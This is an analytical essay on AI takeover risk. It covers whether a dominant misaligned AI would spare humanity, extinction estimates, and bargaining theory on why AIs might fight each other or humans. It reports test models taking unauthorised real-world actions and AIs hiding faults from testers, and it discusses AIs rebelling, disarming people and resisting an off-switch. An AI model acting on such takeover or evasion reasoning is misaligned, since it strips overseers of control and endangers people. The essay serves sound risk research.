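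MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For this to happen, someone has to build a superintelligence, it has to end up with the wrong goals, it has to seek power over people, it has to succeed, and everyone has to die. For all five steps together to be 90% likely, each must be about 98% likely given the ones before. If each were 90% likely, the total would be 59%. MIRI argues that nobody needs to guess the AI's exact goal or plan, since most possible goals would be bad for us and many different routes lead to the same outcome. This argument supports the later steps more than the claim that training will fail to give the AI the right goals.

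A LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* centred on whether experience with weaker AI would carry over to more powerful AI. One participant compared AI to a dragon. What keepers learn from a harmless baby dragon may not apply to an adult that can burn down the city, however slowly it grows, and they get only one chance to find out. If 24 things change as it grows up, and the keepers see early signs of 12 and foresee another six, the remaining six still take them by surprise. A critic replied that two situations can differ without the difference mattering, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. The critic also thought that three years of roughly human-level AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely.

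Both sides accepted that the test is much harder if the AI is working against its testers, because it would then hide the faults that matter. Much therefore depends on whether developers can detect such intentions in weaker models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that models under test at Anthropic have also taken unauthorised actions in the real world, so the Hugging Face incident was not an isolated case. These actions are good evidence that training does not reliably prevent rule-breaking, but much weaker evidence that the models have a lasting wish for power.

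### Reasons a misaligned AI might leave people alone

An AI might want something that takes few resources to provide, and be content once it has it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants with hunger. Almost anyone would steal to avoid starving, but people who have enough to eat don't steal food, so stable societies try to ensure that everyone can get food honestly. Developers could likewise satisfy an AI's odd preferences when these are easy to meet.

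An AI's goals can protect us only if they are limited and the AI is fairly sure of achieving them. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of getting what it wants under human control and would lose everything in a failed revolt. It would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99%. Most AIs would therefore be unlikely to rebel, but a dominant AI is by definition one that could expect to win. This means limited goals protect us mainly before an AI becomes dominant. They would still help a little afterwards, since a contented AI has less use for the land and energy that people depend on. But it might still disarm us to make sure that nobody could ever cut off its supply of what it wants.

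A dominant AI might also keep people alive to trade with them. The economist David Ricardo showed that a party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one. Suppose an AI can design 100 circuits or repair 10 machines in an hour, while a person can design one circuit or repair five machines. In the time a repair takes, the AI could design ten circuits, but the person could design only a fifth of one. If the AI gives the person one circuit for each repair, both gain.

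The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each side keeps what it owns. If the land and energy that support one person could instead run a robot that repairs 50 machines an hour, the AI would do better to take them. MIRI gives the example of horses. Once people had cars, they replaced their horses instead of trading with them, and turned the surplus into glue. Trade protects people only while they do something that the AI cannot get with fewer resources elsewhere, or while the AI would lose more than it gained by taking their property. An AI without enough robots would be in that position temporarily.

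Other animals offer more hopeful comparisons than the horse. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves walk among young gelada monkeys without eating them, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. Most species that could harm each other avoid each other. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to avoid people as well as to remove them, so we can't tell from its strength alone which it would choose.

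The comparison with bees has the same weakness as Ricardo's law, because farmers with a cheaper way to pollinate crops would have less reason to protect bees. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the hope that an AI's tastes would make us valuable to it. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book, they criticise the plan of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to build an AI that cares about truth and curiosity, on the theory that it would value people because they generate truths and are interesting. As an analogy, they describe an AI that values symmetry, which would have no need for human faces because crystals are more symmetrical.

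Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that an AI with a mind very different from ours would be unlikely to preserve us as conservationists preserve rare animals, because the human wish to protect nature is a peculiar accident of our own minds. They add in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that being valued as relics would be horrible too. An AI could keep us in good condition, as a museum keeps its exhibits, without considering what we want. Conservation also has a mixed record with animals, since humans protect a few thousand pandas while clearing the forests where countless less appealing creatures live.

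A more ambitious hope is that any sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes both that intelligent beings converge on the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute, and that an AI with those insights would act on them. The second assumption looks especially weak. A person can understand why a lie is wrong and tell it anyway, and an AI can pass an ethics exam because it was rewarded for passing. Many philosophers hold that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Even if both assumptions were true, the correct morality would have to favour keeping humans alive. A perfectly impartial AI might decide that the Earth could support far more happiness if digital minds replaced humans.

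### How little it would cost to spare us

None of those hopes is necessary if the AI cares about people even slightly. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Because an AI could eventually spread far beyond the Earth, that delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it might eventually use. An AI that devoted even a millionth of its concern to human survival would accept that loss.

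Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI would not spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all of that light would give up only that fraction to leave us ours. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. The same fraction of it is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

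Greenblatt agrees with the point of the comparison, that an AI would need some wish to spare people even if doing so took very little of its resources. He expects that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. But he thinks such complete indifference is less likely than Yudkowsky does. Rich people do spend $77 on things they care about only a little, and Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. It might have picked up some concern for them in training, or it might expect a reward from civilisations it met later that did care about them.

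In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people can care slightly about nearly any idea they come across. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences so freely, and they think that caring about us in the right way is a narrow target. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, arguing that an AI trained well enough to value living people for their own sake would probably not have taken over. That objection is a good one, but it treats alignment as nearly all or nothing, and most people who do serious wrong still have some scruples.

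An AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to save us, and Greenblatt gives several ways this could happen. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept a month's delay, although impatient AIs are also less likely to take over. Several AIs in an industrial race might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect anyone. Or the AI might never act on its concern, just as people and organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities. An AI could also spare people but keep them in shelters while the oceans boiled.

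Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of that, the takeover itself for about 5, and the possibility that an AI would actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition for about 4. Even if humanity survived, he expected about 35% of people to die, which brings the average death toll across all outcomes to about half of everyone alive. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

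Like Turchin and Denkenberger, Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people while taking over. If the AI had an overwhelming lead, the danger would come mostly from what it built afterwards.

### An AI that serves a small group

A dominant AI could also do exactly what its owners wanted. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If an AI adopted a ruling group's aims and then became unrivalled, there might be no visible catastrophe. Electricity and hospitals would still work, and people might be richer than before, but everyone outside the group would have lost any say in how the world was run.

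Tyrannies have ended when dictators died, quarrelled with their heirs, lost wars, or gave an order that the army refused. An AI could prevent all of these, which could make a tyranny permanent. Its soldiers and police would not refuse orders, there would be no foreign power left to lose to, and it could enforce a ruler's wishes long after the ruler died. Citizens could not resist by striking either, because machines would do all the work.

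The group might let everyone else live, since a small elite in a very rich world could support the rest of humanity with a tiny part of its income. This argument is stronger for human rulers than for a misaligned AI, because most people care at least a little whether strangers live or die. But twentieth-century dictators killed millions of their own subjects even though they needed them as workers and soldiers, and a ruler who needed nobody would have one less reason for restraint.

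Ordinary safety work offers little protection against this outcome, because an AI that faithfully obeyed its owner would pass any test of obedience. Protection has to come from the choice of owner. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first partly because he feared that a dictatorship would use it to make its rule permanent. But Katzke and Futerman warned that the winner's own democracy might not survive either. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill said that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that a coalition of several is unlikely to lose all its members that way. Countries that wrote an AI's basic rules together would also be less likely to make it loyal to one head of state.

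A coalition helps only while its members share control. If all the data centres were in one member's territory, a new government there could seize them, and the other members might be unable to retake them by force.

### An AI aligned with humanity

If the dominant AI instead cared about everyone, the gains could be very large. It could end arms races, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. MacAskill told Wiblin about his colleague Tom Davidson's idea that superintelligence could get people to jointly fund things that each cares about only a little, such as ending poverty. For example, a project might cost $50 billion and be worth $100 to each of a billion people. Together they value it at twice its cost, but nobody gains by paying alone, so it may never happen. A system that everyone trusted could collect $50 from each person on condition that all the others paid too.

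The main loss would be self-government. People might vote, make laws and run their own affairs, but only because the AI allowed it. If a majority voted to switch the AI off, obeying might expose people to the dangers it existed to prevent, while refusing for their own good would make the vote a formality. Some philosophers are untroubled by this, and Rendall and colleagues cite Morgan Luck's argument that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Whether one agrees depends on whether freedom requires only that nobody interferes with people, or also that people have the power to prevent interference.

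People disagree about abortion, religion, animals and the distribution of wealth, so it is also unclear what "aligned with humanity" would mean. One proposal is that the AI should follow the values we would hold if we were impartial and ideally rational. Those might be very different from the values anyone holds now, and people would have to trust the AI to tell them what they were. MIRI warns that an AI that had learned only some of our goals could pursue them at the expense of the rest. For example, an AI that had learned to protect our safety but not our independence might forbid mountaineering, motorcycles and most political activity.

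In a democracy, voters can notice such a mistake and reverse it at the next election. With an unrivalled AI, only the AI itself could correct it, so even a small error in its values could last indefinitely. On the other hand, it would not have to compete. Rendall and colleagues worry that an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it had to struggle against powerful misaligned ones, since AIs that put other things before power may lose influence to those that don't. Without that pressure, an AI could leave most decisions to people and keep asking them whether it was getting things right.

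### How likely people think extinction is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as Nolan reported. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries that AI might soon begin to improve itself. His estimate therefore seems to depend largely on the kind of self-improvement that could produce a dominant AI, though it covers any way AI might kill everyone.

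Larger groups have given lower figures. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked for the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median (middle) answer was 10% when the question was about people failing to control advanced AI, and 5% when it was about AI in general. Because the question included disempowerment, some estimates might cover futures in which people live comfortably under an AI's rule.

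Grace and colleagues also report a 2022 forecasting tournament in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants included 88 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and specialists in several fields.

| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | 2025 | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | above 90% |
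| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | above 10% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% or 10% (median) |
| Existential-risk experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% (median) |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | the same | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | the same | 0.38% (median) |

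Only MIRI's figure is mainly about dominance, because MIRI expects a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage very quickly. The other figures would also include a war between AIs, or a terrorist using AI to make a disease. Greenblatt's 25% is closest to the subject because it is conditional on a takeover by misaligned AI, though he allows for several AIs as well as one.

In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives reasons for doubt that could support an estimate as low as the superforecasters'. He thinks the usual stories confuse intelligence with power. An AI that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission, and would face courts, protesters and public outcry. He also thinks it is remarkably hard to kill everyone with a virus, and similar physical limits apply to other weapons.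 The point about planning permission bears on whether an AI could become dominant, but much less on what it would do afterwards, because an AI that had already defeated all opposition would not need permission.

The older figures may also be out of date. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but Walsh notes that by September 2026 it had solved one of the seven most famous. Having misjudged the pace so badly, they might now give different answers about the danger, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had long expected gradual and manageable progress, has become more worried. In September 2026 he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor, and said that most people could die, which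 would still fall short of extinction.

All these numbers are rough estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, has offered several himself, and in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* he describes such estimates as gut feeling. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control. The wording of the question also greatly affects the answers of people who have not thought about the subject before. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public the question in two different ways, the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million.

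Even careful estimates of extinction risk combine the chance that an AI becomes dominant with the chance that it then kills everyone, so two people can agree about what a dominant AI would do to humanity and still give very different estimates. For example, both might accept Greenblatt's 25% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone after taking over. If one of them thought such a takeover was 2% likely, they would put the risk of extinction at 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' estimate. If the other thought it was 40% likely, they would put the risk at 10%, close to Hubinger's.

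## Why two advanced AIs might fight instead of making a deal

If no AI gets far enough ahead to dominate, several advanced AIs may end up with conflicting goals and roughly equal power. They would not necessarily fight, because a war would destroy chips, power stations and factories that both sides could have used. Two clever rivals should prefer a settlement that divides things much as the war would have. Anyone who expects AIs to go to war therefore has to explain why they would fail to make such a deal.

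Wars between states pose the same puzzle. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, worked on it long before he turned to AI. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that an explanation of a war must show what stopped the two sides from agreeing beforehand on something both preferred to fighting, not just that the war was worth fighting for one side. He set aside leaders who are irrational, or who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought both mattered a great deal in practice. Because his model explains why sensible leaders fight, it is a natural starting point for thinking about AIs.

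### The bargaining range

Suppose two AIs, A and B, want a prize worth 100, such as a stock of computing power. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would use up resources worth 10 in fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war. This bargaining range is 20 wide, which is the total value of the resources the two sides would use up in fighting.

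Greed and inequality are therefore not enough to cause a war. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would move up to between 70 and 90, and B would get a worse deal but still do better than by fighting. The lack of a world government to punish an attacker is not enough either, because it leaves both sides free to fight but doesn't explain why they would want to.

The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon thinks the first assumption rarely fails, since rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The second assumption might fail more easily for an AI. If A needed at least 90 for a project and had no use for less, it would prefer a 60% chance of everything to a guaranteed 70. A lottery for the whole prize would give it the same chance without a war, if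 the loser accepted the outcome.

### When the rivals disagree about who would win

Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.85, while B still thinks A's chance is 0.6. A now expects 75 from war and will accept nothing less, but B will concede at most 70. They cannot make a deal, even though war would cost each of them as much as before. With these costs, no deal is possible if A's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher than B's estimate of A's chance.

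Two perfectly rational sides with the same information should make the same estimate of who would win a war. Fearon concludes that a disagreement between them must come from private information, such as a secret plan or an untested weapon. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength or by hiding plans that work only while they stay secret.

In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, but it could not simply announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

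A side may also risk war deliberately. Suppose that B's losses from fighting would be either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. A can demand 70, which B will accept in both cases, or 90, which B will accept only if its losses would be 30. If A thinks the higher figure is 60% likely, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average. This is more than 70, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% risk of war. B cannot prevent this by saying that its losses would be low, because it would say so either way.

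Rational leaders should lower their estimate of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. He suggested that errors of judgement may explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. AIs might make fewer such errors, which is a good reason to expect them to fight less often than states. But better reasoning would not remove their incentive to keep secrets.

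### When neither side can trust the other's promises

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning can still fail to make peace if one of them would later break the deal. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100 in each of four periods. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.95 in every later period. If B fights at once, it expects 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150. To keep the peace, A could let B have the whole first prize, worth 100. From the second period, though, A can expect 0.95 × 300 − 10 = 275 from a war over the remaining 300, so it will leave B at most 25. Peace is therefore worth at most 125 to B, so B attacks in the first period.

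A binding contract would make both better off. If A could commit to giving B 160 over the four periods, B would get more than the 150 it expects from war, and A would get 240 instead of 230. B attacks because A would have no reason to keep that promise. As Fearon points out, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, even if it doesn't fear that A will ever attack.

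With only three periods, B expects 110 from fighting at once and up to 120 from peace, so a deal is possible. It isn't certain, because B gets the full 120 only if it bargains well. In Fearon's own model, the rising side makes all the offers, so B would get nothing after the first period and would fight in this case too.

A longer future makes war more likely because the one prize that A can hand over while it is still weak becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. In Fearon's model the periods go on forever, and B attacks if

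δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances before and after its rise, and c is B's cost of war, with one period's prize as the unit. The number δ, between zero and one, is how much the next period's prize is worth relative to this one's. For very patient rivals, δ is close to one, so the right-hand side is close to zero and almost any rise in A's power is enough. An AI that plans for centuries might be that patient. This is a second justification for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposal to build AIs that care mainly about the near future.

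Slower shifts in power are safer. If A's chance rose in two equal steps, to 0.775 in the second period and 0.95 in the third, A could give B the first prize, worth 100, and would still have to leave B at least 57.5 afterwards. B would then get at least 157.5 from peace, more than the 150 it expects from war. The danger therefore depends on how far power shifts before the two sides can renegotiate. AIs could exchange offers in seconds, but moving chips or inspecting data centres would take time, and fast research could shift power a long way in the meantime.

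The rising side could avert an attack by giving away part of its new strength, for example by sharing better software with its rival. But a concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin, partly because it expected him to use the stronger position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Conceding chips carries the same risk, because an AI that gains some of them gets better at taking the rest.

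Another commitment problem arises when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A has a 0.75 probability of winning when it attacks first but only 0.45 when B does, attacking first is worth 65 to A and 45 to B. Those add up to 110, so however they divide the 100, at least one of them would gain by attacking. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation doesn't help, because the victim couldn't retaliate.

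He doubts that such an extreme case has caused many wars, since even in 1914 the great powers had lived for years with the same weapons without using them. First-strike advantages more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. These advantages could be larger between AIs. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a single attack eliminates a rival that has no defence ready.

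The lecture notes *The Causes of War* also list the cost of maintaining peace as a separate reason for rational actors to fight. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 throughout the four periods, but each side must spend 5 per period on weapons to deter the other. Peace then leaves 360 to divide. An immediate war is worth 230 to A and 150 to B, or 380 in total, if the winner no longer needs to arm. No division of 360 can give both sides as much as they expect from war, so a long and expensive standoff could end in war even if neither side's strength changed.

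### Whether intelligence or obedience would prevent war

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied this theory to AI in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AIs. They argued that even AIs clever enough to fight a terrible war might not avoid one, because they might lack the means to reach a deal or might not mind fighting.

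Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* traces nearly all conflict that leaves rational agents worse off to three causes. The first two, private information and the inability to make credible promises, come from Fearon's work. The third is miscoordination, in which both sides want peace but commit to incompatible versions of it. Intelligence alone does not remove any of these causes. For example, more intelligent AIs would be better at bluffing as well as at detecting bluffs.

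An AI might be willing to fight because it counts only the loss of things it values. If people die but the AI keeps its chips, their deaths may not affect its decision. Suppose that backup copies and well-protected hardware reduce what each AI loses by fighting from 10 to 1. The bargaining range shrinks to between 59 and 61, and A has to overestimate its chances by just over 0.02 to rule out a deal. A war that killed most of humanity but left both AIs nearly unharmed would therefore be easier to start than one that ruined them both.

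Spite would make war more attractive still. If A counted every unit that B has as half a unit lost, the smallest share A would accept in the first example would rise from 50 to about 57. If both AIs were equally spiteful, the range of deals acceptable to both would shrink from 20 to about 7, and if each hated the other's gains as much as it liked its own, the range would disappear. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely but suggests how training could produce milder forms. If developers keep whichever AI scores best relative to its opponents, lowering an opponent's score helps an AI as much as raising its own.

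*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that perfect obedience to human owners would not keep AIs from fighting, because the owners have conflicts of their own. The AIs would act on those conflicts too fast for human ways of settling disputes to work. An AI could not serve as the judge either, because every side would have to trust it.

An obedient AI does have two advantages. Its owner lives in a city that the war might destroy, so the AI would count more of the war's real cost. If that raised the cost to 40 for each side, the range in the first example would widen from 20 to 80. An obedient AI should also ask its owner before it does anything irreversible. Clifton and colleagues warn that this safeguard could fail if the AI's advice had already distorted its owner's judgement, or if a catastrophe left the owner unable to intervene. An AI that expects a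 surprise attack may also think it has no time to ask.

### Bargaining between AI and humanity

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between humanity and AIs whose power is roughly equal to ours. The model would add nothing if the AIs were much stronger, because they would lose so little by fighting. The AIs could begin without a government, through strikes, mutual protection, or rebellion inside existing states. He thinks war between humans and AIs is more likely than war between states, for three reasons.

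People and AIs could not judge each other's strength well, because test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory and there has been no earlier war between them to learn from. Uncertainty alone need not cause a war, since both sides might be equally uncertain and agree on the odds. But Goldstein expects people and AIs to analyse evidence differently, and many people to assume that a machine could never fight back. Leaders who are certain they would win have no reason to offer concessions.

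Power could also shift abruptly, because an AI can suddenly gain an ability that its predecessors lacked. Two obvious subjects for a treaty would make this worse, because people would give up power by letting AIs improve themselves, and AIs would give up power by accepting an off-switch. Even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power.

The third reason is about how bad a war would become. Goldstein uses a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. In each pair of numbers, the first is humanity's payoff and the second is the AIs' payoff.

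| | AIs choose limited war | AIs choose total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity chooses limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humanity chooses total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that the other will. Human armies gain that confidence from conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these lines focal points. They tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose, because an army that spares the other's cities can hope for the same in return. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing equivalent to offer.

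Two AIs would be more alike, and might settle on their own limits on how they fight, such as leaving each other's stored copies alone. That would make the war less destructive for them, but such a rule would not protect people.

Goldstein suggests deliberately creating the missing lines. Governments could publish a list matching each human city with a computing cluster, or give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from peace, and limiting how fast AI improves. The list is the least convincing of these proposals, since an AI that could copy itself elsewhere would lose little if people destroyed a cluster.

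### Whether every ambitious AI would arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger expect AIs to arm themselves whatever their final goals. They define war broadly, so they count both bombs and hacking tools as arms. An AI that wants to survive for a long time, or whose goals cover the whole Earth, will come into conflict with others that want the same resources, and will need the means to defeat them. Even an AI that doesn't seek power must arm itself for as long as the contest lasts, or it will lose to AIs that have armed themselves.

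Benevolent AIs might also fight. An AI that wants to protect everyone must be able to reach everyone, including people under another AI's control. Two benevolent AIs might each believe that it would serve humanity better than the other. If they had the same goals and could prove it, one could switch itself off, but if either suspected the other of lying, both would arm. Their concern for people could become a weakness, since each could threaten to harm people unless the other gave way.

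Distrust matters more than unbounded goals in whether two AIs fight. Unbounded goals do create conflict, because an AI that has them could use any resource its rival holds. But two such AIs could still make a deal, since a share of a very large prize can be better than a war for all of it, and if they trusted each other completely, neither would need weapons against the other. An AI whose only goal is to run one factory well has no reason to fight a rival that leaves the factory alone, but it has reason to arm if it cannot be sure that its neighbours will do so.

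The bargaining model gives more reason to expect AIs to arm than to fight. Suppose new weapons would raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. The bargaining range would move from 50–70 to 60–80, so A could expect about 10 more from a peaceful deal and should be willing to give up nearly that much to get the weapons. If B then does the same, A's chance returns to 0.6 and both have fewer resources than before. They may arm even if they foresee this result. Scientists warned in the 1940s that a nuclear arms race would produce enough weapons to destroy humanity, and the superpowers built them anyway.

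*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful, arguing that powerful agents with clashing goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Much of its evidence comes from nature, but rival species have had a very long time to reach a balance and cannot double their strength in a few months. Two AIs might still settle into a lasting cold war. Turchin and Denkenberger think this is possible but unreliable, because the human Cold War nearly went wrong many times. They add that the balance between two automated militaries could collapse in minutes or less, much as high-speed trading programs contributed to the sudden stock market crash of May 2010.

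### Reading each other's code

AIs might be able to build trust in ways that states cannot, because a program can show a rival its code instead of only making promises. Two ordinary players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma both defect, like the states that race even though both would prefer a pause. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if each player instead submits a program that can read its opponent's program before it chooses.

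The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two copies cooperate with each other. Neither player can do better by switching programs alone, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. This makes the pair a "program equilibrium". But if one programmer adds even a harmless comment to the code, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

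DupocBot avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. A defector cannot exploit it, because no valid proof exists that a defector will cooperate.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the search allows long enough proofs, even though each seems to wait for proof that the other will go first. If a short enough proof existed that the copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that they cooperate would be true if it were provable. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself.

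This could solve the four-period problem. If A's code showed that A would still give B 160 in total after growing stronger, B would have no reason to attack. A's promise must also depend on what B does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that a one-sided promise cannot produce stable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player would take advantage of it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

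An AI can't easily verify that a rival is running the code it shows. Turchin and Denkenberger note that the rival could fake the code. It could also show its real code and replace it later, or keep a second copy of itself elsewhere with different instructions. Ruling this out would require inspecting the hardware in every data centre, which would also show the inspectors where to strike.

Even genuine code may not show a rival what an AI will do. DupocBot is a few lines long, but a modern AI's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned weights, and nobody can yet prove how such a system would act in a war. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that receive only limited information about their opponents. In their experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation, and cooperative programs did better when the most successful programs spread through a population. An AI might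 therefore gain something from letting a rival inspect part of it. However, the experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who trusts wrongly loses only a round, while an AI that trusts wrongly in a war could be destroyed.

### Trusted copies and merged goals

Full disclosure can be dangerous even for an honest AI, because a rival that learns its weaknesses can exploit them. Clifton describes a way around this, in which each AI makes a copy of itself, and the copies inspect one another and report back only what the deal requires. Suppose A really does have a 0.85 chance of winning, thanks to a secret weapon. The copies could confirm the figure without describing the weapon. B would then accept any deal that gave A up to 95, and A would accept anything above 75.

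If AIs can prove their strength, that is sometimes enough to make them reveal it. The strongest will do so to get better deals. Rivals will then assume that any AI that stays silent is weaker, so the next strongest will prove its strength too, and so on. This process can break down if an AI cannot show its strength without giving away the secret behind it.

If the copies meet on A's hardware, A might spy on them or change their report, and B could do the same on B's hardware. Neutral hardware would need a builder that both sides trusted. The report could also reveal too much. If B learns that A is much stronger than it appeared, B knows that A has a secret and can start looking for it. The deal would have to bind B not to use what it learned, which requires the credible promises that the two sides lacked in the first place.

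A "value handshake" would go further. The two AIs would build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, and give it their resources. A successor that gave A's goals 60% of the resources and B's 40% would provide the 240 and 160 that made both better off in the four-period example. A could not upset this division by growing more powerful later, because it would no longer exist as a separate party. But whichever AI handed over its weapons first would be defenceless against the other, and each might keep a hidden copy of itself in case the other cheated. They could reduce the danger by handing over their weapons a few at a time, as long as neither gained a decisive advantage between steps.

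All these methods may arrive too late. Clifton thinks early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An AI that stopped to make itself more transparent could also fall behind, especially if research was moving fast. In the distant future, AIs might become so complex that others could learn how willing one was to fight only by running enormous simulations of it.

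### Promises made in haste

Binding promises can cause wars as well as prevent them. In the first example, suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 65, and B binds itself to accept no less than 45. Either AI would accept the other's demand if it had not bound itself, since B prefers 35 to the 30 it expects from war, and A prefers 55 to 50. But the two demands add up to 110 when there is only 100 to divide, so the AIs fight even though both knew the odds and would have kept any agreement.

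An AI might do this because committing first can get it a better deal. If A visibly committed itself to demanding 69 before B had done anything, B would do better to accept 31 than to fight for 30. B has the same incentive, so both may rush to commit before either knows what the other has done. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to two drivers who speed towards each other and both throw away their steering wheels to show that they won't swerve. In their worst case, each AI builds a weapon that would automatically destroy the world unless the other met its terms, and the two sets of terms conflict.

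Better inspection does not solve this problem and could make it worse. A threat is more useful if the victim can verify that the AI will carry it out, so AIs might make more threats if their threats were more credible. Clifton concludes that AIs that are only somewhat better at making promises might lose more through conflict, even if perfect honesty and commitment would remove the other causes of war.

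One remedy is to make each commitment conditional. An AI could commit to 65 but add that, if this clashed with a rival's commitment, both should move to a second round of bargaining with different rules. This works only if the rival has a compatible rule, and the second round could also end in a clash.

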